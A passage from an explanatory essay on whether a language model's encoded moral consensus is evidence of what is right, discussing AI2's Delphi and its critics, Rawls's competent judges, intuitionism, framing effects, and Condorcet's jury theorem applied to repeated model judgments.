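3. Ask the model for its own verdict without naming a country, then for the share of people in each named country who would agree with it.
4. Compare each estimate with the survey and with two simple guesses, that the country thinks like the United States and that it matches the worldwide average.

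Comparing a model's error with the errors of the simple guesses shows whether the model encodes any information about a particular country. In the diary example, suppose a model estimates Southland's average at 4, when the true figure is 1. The model is off by 3 points, while the worldwide average is off by 4 and Northland's figure by 8, so the model encodes some information about Southland. If the model had estimated 6, the worldwide average would have been closer.

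Existing surveys give some idea of which moral questions would pass. In Vicario and colleagues' data, political violence had little support in any country, whereas views of abortion, divorce and homosexuality differed widely. Eriksson and colleagues found that most societies also rank everyday behaviour in a similar order, even though some are stricter overall. GPT-4o-mini did badly on political violence despite the agreement among people, but this result rests on a single question.

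People also largely agree about whose interests matter most. Dolan (2026), in *Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?*, reports on a study of students in 41 cultural groups, who generally ranked family highest and murderers lowest. But only 21 of the groups ranked foreign citizens and political opponents above coral reefs and old-growth forests. A model that puts a foreigner's interests ahead of a forest's therefore matches about half of these groups. The study can't show how non-students in the same groups would answer.

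## Delphi, and what a consensus proves in ethics

Even if surveys in every country found that most people consider an act wrong, we could still ask whether they are right. The difference between what most people believe and what is right became a subject of public argument in October 2021, when the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a research laboratory in Seattle, put a program called Delphi online. Anyone could type in a situation, such as mowing the lawn at 3am, and get a short moral judgment. The institute reported millions of inputs in the first few weeks (AI2, 2021).

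### How Delphi worked

*Delphi* (2021), the paper that introduced the program, starts from the difficulty of applying broad rules to real situations. Helping a friend is generally good, for instance, but helping a friend spread fake news is not. The researchers trained a language model on examples of people's judgments instead of writing rules for such cases. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives the details.

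The team started with a version of T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, already trained to answer common-sense questions. They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments. About 1.5 million of these came from Social Chemistry 101, the collection of everyday norms. The rest came from three other datasets, including part of ETHICS. In the datasets with information about their workers, most workers were educated, white and American.

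People made far fewer than 1.7 million judgments. Social Chemistry 101 contains 292,000 rules, and the team made about five training examples from each by adding context to the acts, turning statements into questions, and reversing some of the rules. For example, they reversed the rule that it is kind to protect others' feelings to make the statement that it is rude, with "no, it is kind" as the correct answer.

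Delphi could handle three kinds of question:

| Form | Example of a question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form | Killing a bear to please your child | Good, bad or a matter of discretion, with a phrase such as "it's wrong" |
| Yes or no | Women cannot be scientists | Agree or disagree, with a phrase such as "no, women can" |
| Relative | Stabbing someone with a cheeseburger, or over a cheeseburger | Whichever is more acceptable (here, "with") |

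Delphi scored 92.8% on 1,000 examples held back from training. Jiang and colleagues describe this as the share of answers that matched the workers' labels, but the score is based on three workers' votes on whether each answer was plausible. People can find several answers plausible, so the score may overstate how often Delphi gave the most common one. GPT-4 scored 79.5% without seeing any solved examples. Solved examples raised GPT-3's score from 60.2% to 82.8%, so part of Delphi's lead over GPT-4 may come from practice with the format.

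Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the data, about 1,700 examples, and 93.2% after training on all of it. So few examples can't cover the range of everyday life, so most of what Delphi encoded about it probably came from earlier training, and the Norm Bank probably mainly taught Delphi how to answer.

Delphi also took account of context. It called killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. In 259 situations of this kind, added context always moved its answers in the same direction as people's, and by a matching amount in 74.5% of cases.

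### What the public found

Delphi did worse on questions from the public, with an accuracy of a little over 80%, according to GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong*. It rated genocide as wrong, but as acceptable if it made everybody happy. In a test described in The Japan Times (2021), the psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked Delphi whether to kill one person to save others. Its answer was no for saving one person, yes for saving 100, and no for saving 101. It also rated becoming a robot as bad and becoming a cyborg as acceptable, according to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?*.

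Some of Delphi's failures were cultural, such as calling it normal to eat with the left hand in India, where many people find this offensive. Delphi had also learned some prejudice. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, including 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the team changed "have" to "should have", the rate fell to 0.2%.

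Within days, the website carried a disclaimer, and soon visitors had to tick three boxes before asking Delphi a question, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. Many people believed the institute was building a new moral authority. Yejin Choi, who led the research, called this reaction irrational. She compared Delphi to a child, who can learn right from wrong without gaining authority over anyone else.

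### Opinion and verdict

"Most of these crowd workers would call this rude" is a descriptive claim that a survey could disprove. "This is rude" is a normative claim, because it implies that people shouldn't do it. Delphi's training data could support descriptive claims, but the website printed normative ones.

The 2021 paper on Delphi called it a model of descriptive ethics. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), Talat, Blix and colleagues mainly object that a program which issues moral judgments can't avoid being normative, and that Delphi treats the average view as the correct one. An early version of their critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), also argues that a description of a population's moral judgments should include conflicting ones, but that a single moral code can't contain them.

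Talat and colleagues contrast morality with a contest in which visitors guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close to the measured weight, but nobody can check a moral opinion against a measurement. Majority opinion can also be prejudiced, as in parts of Europe where most people hold anti-Roma views. Societies correct such views through argument and dissent, and a program that only outputs the current view gives people no way to take part in that process. This objection would apply even if Delphi predicted opinion perfectly.

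They also point out that many of Delphi's judgments aren't moral. It labeled drinking soy milk bad for someone with a soy allergy, which is a matter of health. It gave the same answer, "you shouldn't," for Mormons drinking coffee and for pregnant women drinking it, although the first case concerns a religious rule and the second medical advice.

"Average" isn't quite the right word for what Delphi produces. Talat and colleagues give the quantity that such training minimises as

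−Σₙ log p(jₙ | sₙ)

where sₙ is a situation and jₙ is a person's judgment of it. If 60% of people call an act rude and 40% call it fine, a model minimises this by giving the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The disagreement is lost when the program prints only the more probable answer. Its users then see the majority's verdict, and a 60% majority looks the same as a 99% one.

Jiang and colleagues maintain that Delphi predicts what US participants would say, and say they don't necessarily endorse those judgments. They agree that Delphi isn't ready to guide people's decisions. They argue that learning from examples leaves less room for researchers' own values than writing rules would. They also cite evidence from law, anthropology and psychology that moral systems have much in common, so a model could learn some matters of wide agreement.

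Talat and colleagues go too far in claiming that a model of moral judgments must be normative. A program could print "about 60% of the American workers in our data would call this rude", and nobody would read that as a command. But Delphi didn't present its answers this way, and a disclaimer doesn't change what they mean.

The human-rights test also undermines the defence that Delphi is purely descriptive. Jiang and colleagues counted every rejected statement as an error because they assumed, without asking the workers, that all groups should have all the rights. If the workers shared a prejudice against homeless people, an accurate description of their views would include it. Olson makes the general point in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* that a purely empirical model gives ethical answers only if it happens to receive ethical data.

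Kilov and colleagues use an analogy with arithmetic. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would be a bad calculator, because it would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller.

### The missing premise

To get from common opinion to a moral conclusion, we need something like this argument:

1. Most people judge that reading a friend's diary in secret is wrong.
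2. If most people judge an act wrong, it probably is wrong.
3. So reading a friend's diary in secret is probably wrong.

A survey, or a model that predicts one, can support only the first step. One defence of the second is that "wrong" simply means that most people disapprove. But then anyone who condemned a popular practice would be contradicting herself, and reformers often condemn popular practices without seeming confused. The more promising defence treats common opinion as evidence, like the statements of several witnesses to an event. Witnesses have to be in a position to know what happened, so this defence depends on who the judges are and how they reached their judgments.

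### Rawls's competent judges

Jiang and colleagues trace their method to the philosopher John Rawls, who they say proposed showing moral scenarios to various people and looking for patterns in their judgments. But in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), Rawls wanted only the considered judgments of competent judges.

For Rawls, a competent judge has at least normal intelligence, knows the relevant facts, is open-minded and aware of her own biases, and can imagine other people's interests as if they were her own. He chose these qualities because they help people find things out. He ruled out defining competence by race or class, or by the conclusions a judge reaches, since agreement among judges selected for their conclusions would prove nothing.

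The judgments have to pass seven tests. The table combines the first two and compares them with how crowd workers usually rate short scenarios.

| What Rawls requires | Crowd workers' ratings |
|---|---|
| The judge faces no consequences and gains nothing from the decision | Usually met |
| The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one | Often ordinary but usually hypothetical |
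| The judge has examined the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to speak | Not met |
| The judge feels certain | Often not recorded |
| Competent judges decide similar cases the same way at other times and places | Can be tested by repeating the survey |
| The judge hasn't consciously applied ethical principles | Probably met |

The last requirement resembles the definition of an intuition as a judgment that doesn't rest on stated reasons, but Rawls allowed a judge to think about the case at length first. He excluded only the systematic use of principles, because he wanted to use the judgments to test those principles.

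The next step is to find what Rawls called an explication, a set of principles that would lead any competent person who applied them to the same verdicts. He thought such principles would probably come close to reasonable ones, if any exist. They had to be stated in ordinary language so that an average competent person could apply them. Delphi's 11 billion parameters don't meet this requirement, even when its predictions are right.

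Most human judgments that researchers have compared with models would also fail Rawls's tests. The Reddit disputes do involve real conflicts, but commenters hear only one side. Rawls would also discard contested cases, because he saw no reason to trust a judgment when competent people disagree about it. His argument therefore gives some support to judgments that are informed, impartial and widely shared, but very little to a bare majority of quick answers.

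### Self-evident duties

Another group of philosophers, the intuitionists, hold that some moral claims need no argument. Their view dominated British moral philosophy until the 1930s, fell into disrepute in the 1940s, and became respectable again late in the twentieth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in Ethics* (2014).

Bedke's *Intuitionism in Ethics*, the entry that replaced it, names W. D. Ross as the intuitionist with the most influence today. Ross listed seven basic duties: to keep promises, make up for wrongs, show gratitude, be just, do good, improve oneself and avoid harming others. He thought each was self-evident, like an axiom in mathematics. Suppose you have promised to help a friend move house but could do slightly more good elsewhere. Ross thought that you should keep the promise, and that ordinary people see the promise itself as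 the reason.

He thought that when duties conflict, the final verdict isn't self-evident and we have to use judgment. This limits how far his view can support an encoded consensus, because surveys and models usually deal with final verdicts. For example, a survey finding that most people would report a dishonest colleague isn't a finding about a self-evident duty.

Like Rawls, Ross chose whose moral judgments to count. He called the moral convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people" the data of ethics, just as sense perceptions are the data of science.

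Robert Audi, a contemporary intuitionist, defines self-evidence more exactly. A truth is self-evident if anyone who adequately understands it is justified in believing it, and knows it if she believes it because of that understanding. Such a truth need not be obvious. One of Audi's examples is that a grandmother can give birth to her own grandchild, which many people see only after some thought. It is obvious that encouraging children to smoke is wrong, but this is not self-evident, because someone could understand the claim perfectly without knowing what smoking does.

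On Audi's definition, a survey can't show that a claim is self-evident. Agreement is at most a sign that people who understand the claim find it true. Bedke adds that understanding the words may be enough to justify a truth about grandmothers, but duties such as Ross's don't seem to follow from the meanings of words, so it is unclear why understanding a claim about them should be enough to justify it. Most recent intuitionists have moved away from self-evidence. Some compare intuitions to the way things look, which normally justifies a belief but can mislead, as when a straight stick looks bent in water.

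### Framing and disagreement

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that moral intuitions are too unreliable to justify belief without outside support. Some change with the wording or order of the questions, even when the morally important facts stay the same. In the best-known example, a health programme that will save 200 of 600 people attracts much more support than the same programme when it is described as one in which 400 will die. People also disagree about many moral questions, and when two people contradict each other, at least one is wrong. We therefore need a reason to think a particular intuition is reliable. But once we rely on that reason, we are inferring the belief, and the intuition no longer justifies it alone.

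Intuitionists answer the point about disagreement by saying that substantive moral truths may not be obvious, so some people will fail to see them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Intuitionism in Ethics*). This explains how disagreement is possible but doesn't show which side is mistaken. If intuitionists say that everyone who disagrees has failed to understand the claim, they can defend any claim this way.

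A better reply is that framing affects some judgments more than others. We still trust our eyes even though a stick looks bent in water, because we have learned where illusions occur. Similarly, a judgment that stays the same when the wording and order change is more trustworthy than one that doesn't. Sinnott-Armstrong can answer that these checks are the outside support he demands, and he seems to be right. But this does little to weaken surveys as evidence, because anyone who cites a survey is already making an inference. To allow these checks, the survey should include reworded versions of its questions.

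The argument counts more against verdicts from models. In the study by Cheung and colleagues, rewording a moral dilemma could reverse most models' advice, while people showed no such tendency. A model's answer to one wording of a question is therefore weaker evidence than a survey of people given the same wording.

### The consensus on slavery

For much of history, in many societies, most people whose opinions were recorded accepted slavery. Talat and colleagues use its nineteenth-century defenders as an example, and cite John Stuart Mill's observation that one age's universal belief can seem absurd to the next. A model trained only on a slaveholding society's published text would probably have encoded acceptance of slavery, and might have predicted the opinions of the time very well.

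One reply is that the judgment in favor of slavery fails Rawls's tests, because slaveholders stood to gain from it, few of them imagined enslaved people's interests as their own, and enslaved people had no fair chance to speak. The apparent consensus also left out most of the people with the strongest reason to object. On this view, slavery shows that a privileged group's opinion is bad evidence, but informed and impartial agreement may still be trustworthy.

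The reply is sound but easier to apply in hindsight. Many defenders of slavery considered themselves reasonable and impartial, and people today may be making similar mistakes about interests they find hard to imagine. Testing a model against current opinion could not detect such a mistake, because current opinion would contain it too.

Still, opponents of slavery could appeal to judgments their audience already shared, such as that it is cruel to take a child from its mother. One widely shared judgment can count against another. Rawls later built this into his method of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and judgments to each other and may have to give up a popular belief that doesn't fit with the rest.

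### When agreement adds evidence

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in the eighteenth century when a majority is more reliable than its members. His jury theorem applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. Suppose an odd number of judges, n, each have a probability p of being right, and judge independently. The probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

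where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k judges from n. These are some results:

| Number of judges | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 50% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 50% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 50% | 2% |

Adding judges makes the majority more reliable only if each judge does better than chance. If each does worse, a larger crowd is more likely to be wrong. In ethics, we can't measure how often people are right without already knowing the right answers, so Condorcet's jury theorem can't prove that common opinion is reliable. It shows how much agreement would add if people were already better than chance. If moral questions have no correct answers, the theorem doesn't apply.

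The judges must also be independent, meaning that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If 11 people all copy the same judge, they are right only as often as that judge, 60% of the time. Suppose instead that they all repeat the same newspaper, which is right 60% of the time, on half of all questions, and judge independently on the other half, where their majority is right 75% of the time. Overall, the majority is then right 68% of the time (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.75). Even with an unlimited number of judges, the figure can't rise above 80%.

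People can share mistakes without copying each other. Societies with little contact accepted slavery, and in each of them powerful people profited from it. Agreement between distant societies is better evidence than agreement among neighbours, but only if the distant societies don't share a motive for being wrong.

### One model many times, or many models once

A researcher who asks one model the same question 11 times doesn't get 11 independent judgments. If the model always gives the same answer, the majority is only as reliable as one reply. If its answers vary, repetition helps a little. Suppose a model gives the right answer 80% of the time on two-thirds of questions, and 20% of the time on the other third. One reply is then right 60% of the time, and the majority of 11 replies is right 66% of the time. More replies can't raise that above 67%, because repetition only shows which answer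 the model gives most often, and on a third of the questions that answer is wrong.

Kilov and colleagues first collected five responses from each model for every case, but used only one because the five were so similar. The six models' average scores for similarity in meaning ranged from 0.58 to 0.82, where values near 1 indicate very similar texts.

Different models are better than copies of one model, but their developers train them on much of the same text and in similar ways. We can't tell from agreement alone how dependent they are, because good judges also agree when they are both right. Two independent judges who are each right 90% of the time give the same answer to 82% of yes-or-no questions (0.9² + 0.1²). Shared mistakes are more informative. Suppose two models each predict the majority opinion wrongly on 15% of statements. Both would be wrong on about 2% of statements if their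 errors were independent, and on 15% if they always erred together.

Some results suggest that models' errors overlap only partly. On the common-sense statements, a combination of 35 models explained about twice as much of the variation in people's scores as the best single model. But on the Reddit disputes, a panel of ten models was barely closer to people's judgments than the best single model. Frontier models also agreed with each other much more than people did about which principles made an act wrong.

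These comparisons measure how well models predict opinion. No similar test exists for moral truth, and a prejudice that is common in the training text could affect every model. When several models agree that an act is wrong, we should usually treat their agreement as better evidence of what the text contains, but only slightly better evidence that the act is wrong.

### What an encoded consensus can be used for

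Despite these arguments, a model can still report what people think, because doing so doesn't assume any link between opinion and truth. The report should state the population, the date, and the share of people who agree. It can still be inaccurate, but a new survey can correct it.

A model could also supply material for the kind of reflection Rawls described. A philosopher who proposes a principle could ask a model for common verdicts on hundreds of cases, look for conflicts with the principle, and then examine the important ones with real people. Jiang and colleagues tried to automate part of this process. They combined Delphi's predictions for an act, its parts and its paraphrases with ten general rules, such as "do not kill". A program then identified the judgments that caused contradictions and settled on an overall verdict. Delphi alone classed mass genocide for the greater good as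 neutral, but the combined system classed it as negative. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on strongly charged questions from the public but fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. The researchers chose the rules, however, so the result depends partly on their moral views.

People can also use an encoded consensus to check whether their conclusions are unusual. If someone concludes that a surgeon may kill one visitor to save five patients, she should know that most people disagree, and look for a faulty premise. How much weight she should give their disagreement depends on how reliable common opinion is about such cases. Suppose that her argument and common opinion are independent, and that arguments like hers are right 70% of the time. If common opinion is right 90% of the time, the chance that it is right here is 79% (0.9 × 0.3 divided by 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7). If it is right only 60% of the time, the chance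 falls to 39%, and she should keep her conclusion. An early opponent of slavery would also have found that most people disagreed, and would have been right to keep opposing it after checking the argument.
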